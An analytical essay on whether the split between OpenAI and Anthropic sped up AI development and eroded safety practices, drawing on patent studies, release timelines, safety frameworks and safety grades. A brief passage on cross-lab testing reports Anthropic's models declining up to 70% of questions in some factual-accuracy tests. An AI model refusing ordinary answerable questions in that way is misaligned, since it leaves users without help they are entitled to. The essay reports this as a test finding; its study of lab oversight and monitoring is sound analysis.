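Working out a protein's structure involves both kinds of work. Growing a usable crystal is unpredictable, and changing a single amino acid can decide whether it works. Building a model of the protein afterwards is mostly a matter of steady effort. Hill and Stein argue that several teams are useful while all of them are still trying to start, because it is more likely that at least one will succeed. Once one team has succeeded, a second doesn't improve the chance of success and only pressures the first to rush. This comes from their theoretical model rather than their data, but it suggests that rivals are most useful at the stage where tchauvin expected them to hinder progress.

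Structural biologists once had a similar informal rule. If a team had grown crystals of a protein, others usually let that team finish solving the structure. The rule broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce. Scientists now keep quiet about what they are working on, which may slow discoveries that depend on combining several people's ideas.

The Bell data also count against the idea that competition narrows research. After the break-up, patents in Bell's fields covered about 7% more technical subcategories than expected from the comparison, or 9% more with Bell's own patents left out. Watzinger and Schnitzer conclude that Bell had been trying too few approaches. The wording of new patents also became less like that of earlier ones, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

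In the disk drive industry, rivalry had its clearest effect when spin-outs sold technology that established firms had already invented. If AI labs behaved the same way, a split would speed up the release of existing capabilities more than the search for new ones. A split could still bring transformative AI sooner if earlier products raised the money for larger training runs.

### How AI labs differ

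Economists usually welcome more innovation, but in the argument about lab splits, faster progress is the first step towards harm. Evidence that competition increases innovation therefore supports the worry about splits. However, patents measure the output of a whole industry, while the arrival of transformative AI depends on the leading lab. Telecommunications companies could have filed 19% more patents without the leading company innovating any faster.

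Frontier labs also cost far more than disk drive companies did. Two or three engineers could start a drive company, so investors could back dozens and let most of them fail. A frontier lab needs billions of dollars a year, which few founders can raise. Departures are therefore less likely to produce a serious rival, but one that does will affect competition far more than a fortieth drive maker could. Fewer outsiders could also make up for any output lost in a forced break-up, so the 24% fall at Bell's own successors might be more relevant than the rise elsewhere, although Bell's successors were not two rival labs.

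The cases also differ in how much of the harm from rushing falls on those who rush. A drive maker whose products fail loses customers, which gives it a reason to be careful. When the biologists in Hill and Stein's study did poor work, much of the harm fell on whoever needed the protein structure next. AI labs resemble the biologists in that most victims of a catastrophe would be outsiders. But the labs' own staff would be victims too, so a lab that took the danger seriously would have a much stronger reason to be careful than the biologists had.

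## Did the splits at OpenAI speed up AI?

OpenAI has split once and nearly split a second time. In 2020 and 2021 a group of senior staff left and founded Anthropic, which now has higher sales than OpenAI. In November 2023 almost everyone at the company threatened to leave for Microsoft, then stayed. Journalists and participants have described both episodes in enough detail to estimate roughly how many months earlier or later some of the steps could have happened.

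It also matters whether a step brought forward the release of a product or the research behind it. An earlier release brings transformative AI closer only if it speeds up later research, for example by attracting more money.

### How Anthropic's founders left

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned in late 2020 with six other senior employees. They founded Anthropic early the next year, and seven more OpenAI staff soon joined them, according to Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Inside Anthropic*.

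Amodei gave his reasons for leaving OpenAI in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. His group had realised early that AI systems would keep improving if developers trained them with more computing power and data. They expected huge consequences for the economy and national security, and didn't feel that OpenAI's leaders were taking the responsibility seriously. Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) gives a similar reason, that he wanted to build a more trusted model. One person who spoke to Amodei at the time told Perrigo that Amodei distrusted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Amodei declined to comment.

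Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, found plenty of evidence for the safety explanation but also a long personal quarrel. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises her account. Amodei and Brockman fought over control of the language models, and Amodei felt overlooked, for example when he was left out of a meeting with Barack Obama. Amodei, unlike Brockman, also found it unacceptable that OpenAI might one day sell AGI to governments.

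The founders left when they did partly for competitive reasons. One of them told Karen Hao, a journalist who has written a history of OpenAI, that they were "on a clock". The cost of training a frontier model was rising so fast that a new lab would soon be unable to catch up. They therefore meant to build frontier models from the beginning.

Anthropic's early money came largely from people who worried about AI risk or had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the resources available. They included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The cryptocurrency company FTX invested $500 million before it collapsed. According to Perrigo, by mid-2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion, with Amazon and Google among the investors, and had grown from about 50 employees to 500 in two years.

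At first, investors paid for nearly all of Anthropic's computing power. Its revenue in 2023 was $41 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, less than a tenth of the $433 million that Josh You estimates it spent on compute that year.

### Scaling before the split

In 2025 a critic from the AI safety community called Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists", meaning that they sped up AI while giving safety as the reason. The critic, who set out to give only the case against Anthropic, argues that scaling up the GPT models at OpenAI and building a competitor at Anthropic each shortened timelines so much that nothing else the founders did could make up for it.

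The evidence about GPT is strong. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) acknowledges that members of its founding team worked out the scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more computing power and data, and then led the training of GPT-3. Some of them also helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that later made such models useful as assistants. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, when a training run on a few dozen chips counted as large. Some colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually, but Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever supported him.

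GPT-3 made researchers at Google, DeepMind, Meta and several Chinese companies want to build large language models too, but most of their managers declined to pay for them on a large scale until ChatGPT came out. The critic guesses from this that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

Even if that guess is right, we can learn little from it about splits, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 while it was still one organisation. Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible so that it would have time to make its models safe before others caught up. Google and DeepMind were already competing with OpenAI, so a lab can race without having split.

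The split might even have slowed OpenAI by taking away the people who had led its scaling work. If so, OpenAI still kept its lead. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic took about three years after launching Claude to catch up with OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a Reuters report from June 2026.

### Why ChatGPT came out in November 2022

Only the accusation about founding a competitor concerns the split, and the best evidence for that accusation is the timing of ChatGPT's release. In 2022 some OpenAI employees were working on a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was reportedly working separately on a chat interface. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had at one point considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot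 and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on 30 November.

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, so the rumours may have brought ChatGPT forward by about three and a half months. The true figure could be smaller, since OpenAI might have hurried anyway for some other reason, or larger, since the original plan might have slipped. In either case, the order brought forward a release. OpenAI must have built ChatGPT on models it already had, because nobody could have trained a new frontier model from scratch in two weeks.

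But this release did change research elsewhere. According to Hao, it led Google's leaders to declare a "code red", Mark Zuckerberg to commit Meta's resources to generative AI, and Chinese investors to start funding very large models. If the boom began three and a half months sooner, much of the research spending that followed also began that much sooner.

Transformative AI would then arrive sooner, but by less than three and a half months, because research was already under way before the boom. If the boom doubled the speed of progress, the field would otherwise have made half as much progress in the three and a half months before March 2023, so the early start gained it about seven weeks. If the boom tripled the speed, the gain would be ten weeks.

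Those weeks are a real harm, but a much smaller one than the years the critic attributes to OpenAI as a whole. The evidence for them also depends on anonymous accounts of a plan that OpenAI had only considered.

### The chatbot Anthropic held back

When the rumours reached Altman, Anthropic was not about to release its chatbot. It had trained the first version of Claude months earlier and decided not to release it. Anthropic says it trained the model in spring 2022, while Perrigo reports that training finished that summer, about three months before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

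In an interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, Amodei said the company had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive". He had been less certain in 2024, when he told Perrigo that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". These explanations all come from Anthropic, which benefits from a reputation for restraint, but the company did give up the chance to be first.

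If Claude had been released in the summer before ChatGPT and had set off the boom instead, the boom would have started about three months earlier. A spring release would have moved it forward by six months or more. But a chatbot from a company of 50 people might have gone largely unnoticed. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Claude's release was delayed by roughly six months. The delay affected the release more than the research, because Anthropic kept studying the model.

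Anthropic therefore delayed the boom compared with a break-off lab that released its chatbot immediately. But if Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023 to release a chatbot. If these dates are right, Anthropic's restraint reduced the acceleration caused by the split but did not eliminate it.

Anthropic's restraint also failed to reassure OpenAI. Altman had heard about Claude, but either he didn't know that Anthropic was holding it back or he didn't expect that to last. Amodei has compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. One player's restraint can lead the other to hold back only if the other can see it. If Anthropic had told OpenAI in 2022 that it would not release Claude first, and OpenAI had believed it, Altman would have had less reason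 to hurry.

### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and claimed new records on a wide range of tests. Some people who had supported the company felt betrayed. Moskovitz had come away from a conversation with Amodei believing that Anthropic was committed not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch. At least one other person who had discussed the policy with Amodei in 2022 had understood that Anthropic would build frontier models for safety research but release only second-best ones.

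Anthropic had never published a promise not to advance the state of the art. In its *Core views*, the company pledged only to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". One employee said that before joining he had understood the strategy as thinking carefully about each release, rather than never advancing the state of the art.

It is also unclear whether Claude 3 advanced the frontier at all. Anthropic mostly compared its largest version, Opus, with the original GPT-4, which was a year old. OpenAI's newer GPT-4 Turbo had been available since November 2023 and beat Opus on every standard test for which a reader could find scores for both. It also scored higher on an informal test of 267 word puzzles, by 31.0 to 27.3. Opus looked stronger on a set of graduate-level science questions, but GPT-4 Turbo had no published score for these. Anthropic later told someone who asked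 that it had believed Claude 3 was noticeably beyond the state of the art and that it had no policy against releasing such models.

Judging by the published scores, Claude 3 advanced the public frontier very little, but it could still have brought later models forward by making OpenAI hurry. Riggs (2024), in *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative?*, considers what would happen if OpenAI responded by launching its next model three months early. That model would have to beat Claude 3, so OpenAI could hardly shorten its training and would probably cut safety testing or product testing instead. This would make the release riskier without speeding up the research.

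OpenAI's researchers might also have learned something from Claude 3, because a rival's achievements can suggest which methods are worth trying. Riggs thought it unlikely that the model contained any advance OpenAI lacked, and guessed that such hints would bring transformative AI forward by three months at worst.

The release could even have slowed the field by making AI less profitable. bhauth (2024) points out in *Anthropic AI made the right call* that a monopoly on the best version of a world-changing technology would give OpenAI great pricing power. A close competitor reduces that power and the return investors can expect. The price of having AI process a given amount of text at the same level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, according to Morningstar figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. But investment has grown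 enormously over the same period, because customers use far more AI as it gets cheaper, so any deterrent effect of lower prices on investors has been outweighed. Since late 2025 Anthropic alone has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers.

The disagreement over what Anthropic had promised matters more to the argument about splits than the test scores do. Many supporters thought the split was safe because they expected the new lab to stay slightly behind the frontier. In Gan's model, a very cautious break-off lab, one that barely advances, does almost no harm. By March 2024 Anthropic was openly competing to have the best model, so that result no longer applied to it.

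### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's main defence is that safety research needs frontier models. *Core views* gives four reasons:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge the answer.
- Researchers need to see how methods that work today change as models grow.
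- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models.

In *Core views*, Anthropic also acknowledged that it must make every effort to avoid research that "accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies". But it thought that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers working on systems far behind the frontier.

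Amodei's favourite example of the benefits is mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had paid for this research for about four years while it had no commercial value, and had published all of it so that others could use it. In May 2024 the company announced that it had found millions of patterns inside a version of Claude, each representing a concept, and that switching them on and off changed how the model behaved. The critic who called the founders accelerationists replies that this field has produced little that would keep a powerful system safe.

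The four reasons support having access to frontier models, but they don't show that the researchers needed to found a competitor. OpenAI also had such models, although Amodei's group thought it could not do the work properly there. The four reasons also don't explain why Anthropic had to sell its models to the public. It had to do so mostly for financial reasons, because a lab that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on compute has to attract investors and, sooner or later, customers.

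In the earlier example, outside researchers add one unit of useful knowledge a year. If the split left them with three and a half months less to work, they lost about 0.3 units. For the defence to hold, Anthropic's safety research would have to give everyone at least 0.3 units more than the same people would have contributed at OpenAI. That seems achievable over five years, but if the split took away two years, Anthropic would have to provide two extra units. The cases for and against Anthropic both depend on the size of the acceleration, which *Core views* does not try to estimate.

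Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI can show which lab behaved better, but not how one undivided lab would have behaved. Amodei describes the years since the split as almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running a lab, but the ChatGPT episode shows that the labs influenced each other, so they weren't the independent cases an experiment needs.

### How the rivals redirected each other's research

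The labs later influenced each other's research more directly. Around late 2024 Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. In late 2025 Anthropic released a powerful update to its coding tool, Claude Code. According to Reuters, OpenAI responded by putting more resources into its own, Codex, and into software for businesses.

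When Anthropic copied OpenAI's reasoning models, it did not move the leader forward, so the date when the first lab reaches transformative AI need not have changed. Competition over coding tools is more likely to have changed that date, because programming is a large part of AI research and better tools help both labs build their next models faster. METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in its own research. If rivalry led either lab to improve its coding tools sooner, it sped up AI research as well as their launch.

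Nobody has estimated by how many months this sped up AI. Coding was an obvious use for language models, and an undivided OpenAI would surely have pursued it. But OpenAI made much of its money from ChatGPT subscriptions, and it might have put fewer resources into coding if Anthropic hadn't succeeded at it.

By the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI, $17 billion against $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. The gap is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the market valued the company at $1.8 trillion, above OpenAI's most recent private valuation of $1.27 trillion.

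OpenAI has been catching up again. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's sales to businesses doubled in the third quarter, helped by discounts meant to undercut Anthropic.

Competition on this scale makes waiting very costly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to a Hürriyet Daily News report on the company's share prospectus. In 2022 Anthropic could hold a model back for six months because it had almost no sales to lose. A similar delay today would endanger most of its income, and it would still have to pay for chips and servers. In the prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals. Early in 2026 the company also dropped its promise to refrain unilaterally from developing a model it didn't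 know how to make safe, according to *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026).

The personal quarrel has also lasted. In February 2026 Altman and Amodei refused to hold hands for a group photograph at a summit in India, and in a memo that leaked a few weeks later Amodei called OpenAI's statements about a Pentagon contract "mendacious". The quarrel evidently hasn't stopped the two companies from cooperating where their interests coincide. They have sometimes tested each other's models for safety before release, and The Information (2026) reported in July that they were quietly working together in Washington.

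### The weekend OpenAI nearly broke apart

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it was removing Altman because he "was not consistently candid" with it (Robson, 2023, *Google-backed Anthropic’s CEO declines OpenAI’s offer for merger*). Over the next few days, Altman and other important staff agreed to join Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. By Monday nearly all of OpenAI's more than 700 employees were threatening to quit, according to Dastin and Dugar (2023), and many were prepared to follow Altman. Hao told Tech Policy Press that the crisis had begun a year earlier with the release of ChatGPT, which made OpenAI's old quarrels matter far more.

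If the staff had left for Microsoft, the split would have differed from Anthropic's founding. Microsoft already had chips, data centres and money, so they would not have needed years to build a new lab. Most of the company would also have gone, leaving OpenAI with few staff.

While the outcome was still open, two LessWrong users debated in *Dialogue on the Claim* whether the events were good news. One argued that they had reduced existential risk. This user expected the people keenest to race towards AGI to move to Microsoft, a bureaucracy that the user thought stifled dynamic organisations. OpenAI, arguably the leading lab, would either close or concentrate on safety. Its exit from the race would lengthen timelines and weaken the competition.

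The other user expected the race to intensify. Altman seemed able to cut through bureaucracy, and Microsoft had good reason to leave him alone, as it had reportedly done with LinkedIn and GitHub after buying them. His team would have more money, fewer restrictions and fewer colleagues urging caution than before. Google would feel more threatened and compete harder. This user predicted that new GPT models would keep appearing at the same rate or faster.

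They agreed that the main question was how productive the departing employees would be at Microsoft. The more pessimistic user also feared that the board's clumsy handling of the affair would make companies and governments less willing to listen to anyone worried about AI risk. The optimist thought this damage would be small compared with the benefit of taking a leading lab out of the race.

Altman returned as chief executive within days, and most of the staff never left. A note added to the dialogue 36 hours later reads "Well that model sure got downweighted quickly." Nobody found out how productive OpenAI's researchers would have been at Microsoft.

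Even if they had achieved nothing there, transformative AI would have been delayed by no more than OpenAI's lead over the next lab. Anthropic released a model that matched the original GPT-4 about a year after GPT-4 came out, which suggests that OpenAI's lead in public models was about a year at most. The delay would probably have been shorter than that, since some of the unhappy staff would have taken jobs at Google or Anthropic and helped them catch up.

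That same weekend, OpenAI's board tried to undo the earlier split. It asked Amodei to replace Altman and perhaps merge the two labs, but he declined both, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023). A former OpenAI executive later said in a deposition that the board had considered a merger only "extremely briefly".

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, mergers help because they leave fewer teams racing, but this merger might not have reduced the number. News of the proposal infuriated many OpenAI employees, who were already threatening to leave. If Amodei had accepted, many of them would probably have followed Altman to Microsoft, again leaving two labs, one run by Amodei and the other by Altman with Microsoft's money.

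## Do rival labs neglect safety, or compete on it?

tchauvin also expected rivalry to make each lab neglect safety work relative to capabilities work. This differential neglect can happen even while a lab's safety team grows. Suppose a lab has 50 people on safety and 200 on capabilities, and two years later has 100 and 800. It has doubled its safety staff, but their share has fallen from 20% to 11%.

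### What the labs disclose

Outsiders trying to detect differential neglect would want to know what share of a lab's staff, compute and published papers is devoted to safety, and how long the lab tests each model. Papers are the easiest to count, but they can overstate safety's share of a lab's work because labs keep much of their capabilities research secret. Testing time is also hard to interpret, since a lab that automates its tests may finish sooner without checking any less.

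Frontier labs don't regularly publish the safety share of their staff or compute, so Gan had to assume 5%. Partial figures tend to come out when a lab changes course. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in late 2026, mostly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Transfers like these quickly change the ratio of safety staff to capabilities researchers because they increase the first group while shrinking the second. In a lab with 200 people on safety and 800 on capabilities, moving 150 across would raise the ratio from 0.25 to 0.54. But the number of transfers doesn't reveal Anthropic's actual ratio, before or after.

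The best-known figure for safety compute is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give 20% of its computing resources to a new safety team (Salib 2024, *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*). The pledge covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. If a lab's compute triples every year, as OpenAI's spending on it roughly has, a fifth of today's amount is less than 1% of what the lab will have in three years. OpenAI could therefore have kept its pledge while safety's share of its compute fell sharply.

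OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That is a substantial addition, but it goes to watching today's models rather than learning how to align later ones. Whether it offsets neglect of alignment research depends on which kind of work one thinks matters more.

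### Promises with exceptions for rivals

Leading labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some now include exceptions that depend on what competitors do, and these exceptions are the clearest written evidence that rivalry affects safety.

OpenAI announced such an exception in April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly admit the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

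The condition about overall risk may be easier to meet than it sounds. Once anyone can use one unsafe model, a second adds less danger than the first, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack can already get it.

Each additional lab makes it more likely that the clause will be triggered. If each rival had a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the chance that at least one would do so would be 10% with one rival, 19% with two and 27% with three. These figures are invented, and a cautious break-off lab would add less risk than an average one. Anthropic is unlikely to be the kind of careless rival OpenAI had in mind, so its founding probably did little to raise the chance of triggering the clause.

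Anthropic changed its own policy more drastically in February 2026. The original version, quoted by PC Gamer, implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if capabilities outpaced its ability to follow its safety procedures. It tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. One outside critic recalls employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. After the change, Semafor reported, a board member defended the new, more flexible approach as better than committing in advance to a fixed course.

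The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company gave up its promise to pause because of a collective action problem, in which each company's sensible choice leaves everyone worse off. If a careful lab paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise in anticipation of what rivals might do.

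Anthropic replaced the promise with three narrower ones, two of which apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
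- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first promise is useless if a rival is close behind, as is the second if even one rival is careless. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei said when he announced a delay in November 2026 (Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). An undivided lab with a long lead would have had to keep the first promise for longer. The most direct way a split could weaken a written commitment is by creating a new lab that removes the lead the promise depends on. Anthropic says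 it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

Anthropic gave reasons other than competition for some earlier changes. In October 2024 it began to allow six months of improvements between full assessments instead of three, saying that the shorter interval made its teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025 it decided that one of its security standards need not protect against sophisticated insiders, because the dangers at that level did not depend much on stolen models. Both changes made it easier to keep developing models, but a lab without rivals might have made them too.

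Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and some companies make their pledges conditional on what competitors do. Google DeepMind and Meta did not come from the OpenAI split, so if they retreated at about the same time as OpenAI and Anthropic, the split can't be the whole explanation.

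### Faster tests and lower grades

OpenAI has significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to reports cited by The Decoder. OpenAI explains that it now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it has built automated tests that can keep up. Experts still carry out slower investigations alongside these tests. OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a risk that the framework must cover. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of both that decision and the clause about rivals.

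Faster tests are not necessarily worse, though biologists who raced seem to have done poorer work, judging by the archive that Hill and Stein studied. Outsiders have no such archive for AI safety tests. To tell whether a shortened review was worse, they would need to know which dangerous behaviours a longer one would have caught, and even the lab would not know that.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks, tries to compare AI companies' safety practices by having experts grade them. For the July 2026 edition, seven panellists judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and survey answers from the five companies that responded. The "existential safety" category covers the companies' strategies for controlling very advanced AI, their monitoring and their support for safety research.

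| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Four grades fell and one rose, which is consistent with competition eroding safety. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which split from it, have the two highest scores. If rivalry between former colleagues were especially harmful to safety, these two labs should score lower than companies with no such history. Before 2021, OpenAI may have attracted people who cared about safety, and both labs may still benefit from this.

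A lab can also rank highly while seriously neglecting safety. The panel judged the best attempts at existential safety "entirely inadequate". When the previous edition came out, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found it jarring to see companies pursue superintelligence without a plan for managing it. The grades measure practices against a fixed standard, so we can't tell from them whether safety's share of the work is rising or falling. The panel considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI first paused its training.

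### When cautious staff leave

A split can also make the parent lab less cautious by taking away the people most likely to ask for more tests or argue against a release. OpenAI lost its vice president of safety and policy to Anthropic's founding team, but it later appointed others to lead its safety work. In 2023 it set up Superalignment, a team meant to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people before anyone built them. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback.

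The team lasted less than a year. Both its leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute", despite the 20% pledge, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Two members of OpenAI's governance team, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, had also left in the preceding months. The board members most concerned about safety had lost their seats after trying to remove Altman.

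Salib, a law professor, argued that the resignations were themselves evidence of neglect. OpenAI had the best models to study and immense resources, he reasoned, so people who believed AI was deadly would leave only if the company had stopped supporting their work. The argument would be stronger if they had nowhere else to go, but Leike moved to Anthropic, where he could continue the same kind of research on frontier models. The earlier split had made it much easier for safety researchers to leave OpenAI.

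Safety researchers who can easily move to a rival lab have more power to demand better conditions for their work, but when they do move, safety work becomes concentrated at the lab that already takes it most seriously. Suppose that a lab with one safety team has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, one with two teams has a 6% chance, and one with three has a 4% chance. Two labs with two teams each then have a combined risk of 11.6%. If one team moves to the other lab, the combined risk rises to 13.6%, even though the field has as many safety researchers as before. The increase in risk would be smaller if the researchers published their findings and their former lab used them, or if that lab had been ignoring the researchers before they left.

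OpenAI kept or rebuilt some internal checks. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards for each dangerous model, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and the index's panel wants to end their power to overrule the group. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety decisions. In 2026 Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, made one of the most cautious public statements. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

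Days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the supposedly cautious lab that had split from OpenAI, because he did not want to contribute to what he saw as a dangerous race between the two. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best. Hubinger also admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

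People who leave a lab can still restrain it from outside. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's more cautious mood in September 2026 followed resignations and widely shared warnings from former researchers.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's answer to the charge that rival labs neglect safety is that they can raise each other's standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's aim as making "safety something on which AI companies compete".

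Safety frameworks are the best example of rivals following one another. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. The order suggests that Anthropic's example mattered, though governments were also asking for such frameworks, and companies signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. If OpenAI had not split, the people who wrote Anthropic's policy might have written one there, and Google could then have copied it. But as OpenAI employees, they could not have embarrassed the company by publishing a framework before it did.

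Labs can just as easily follow each other in weakening their safety commitments. OpenAI announced its exception for careless rivals ten months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

Anthropic's third promise about competitors, to try to match a rival's better safeguards, is a written commitment to a race to the top. But it covers only safeguards that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost. It would help inexpensive improvements, such as better filters for dangerous requests, spread through the industry. It would do much less to spread safeguards that cause months of delay, which are the ones that rivalry discourages.

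Competition for recruits has a similar limit. Amodei asks new employees to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, which relies on those employees being frank. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that a candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for, which could give other companies a false idea of what recruits care about. thezvi's larger objection is that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, and so encourages others to do both. If its standards are still far too low, getting rivals to copy them does little to make up for the extra speed. thezvi adds that a lab could set an example from second place, and that Amodei admits this.

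In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

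This is the clearest benefit that depended on having separate labs. A company tends to test for the failures it already knows about, and a rival brings different tests. Two teams inside one company could check each other's models, but their managers could keep embarrassing results quiet. Still, any two labs could have run the exercise, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It was also voluntary, and Goldman asks how much cooperation on safety to expect from companies whose leaders so obviously dislike each other.

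Customers do not always reward caution. The US Defense Department demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Future of Life Institute recounts that Anthropic lost the contract, while OpenAI reached its own deal with the department. A customer that dislikes one lab's conditions can put pressure on it by turning to another. If OpenAI had never split, the department would have had one fewer supplier, though it could still have approached Google or xAI.

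Regulators give labs a reason to improve safety that doesn't depend on rivals. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. An undivided lab would have had to comply with the same rules. Labs may also compete to shape those rules. In September 2026 OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

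### Rivals that slowed down

In the first half of 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said they could support slowing or pausing development. The Future of Life Institute noted that each offer depended on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time, on terms everyone could verify. None of the companies had agreed to go first, but OpenAI agreed to within weeks.

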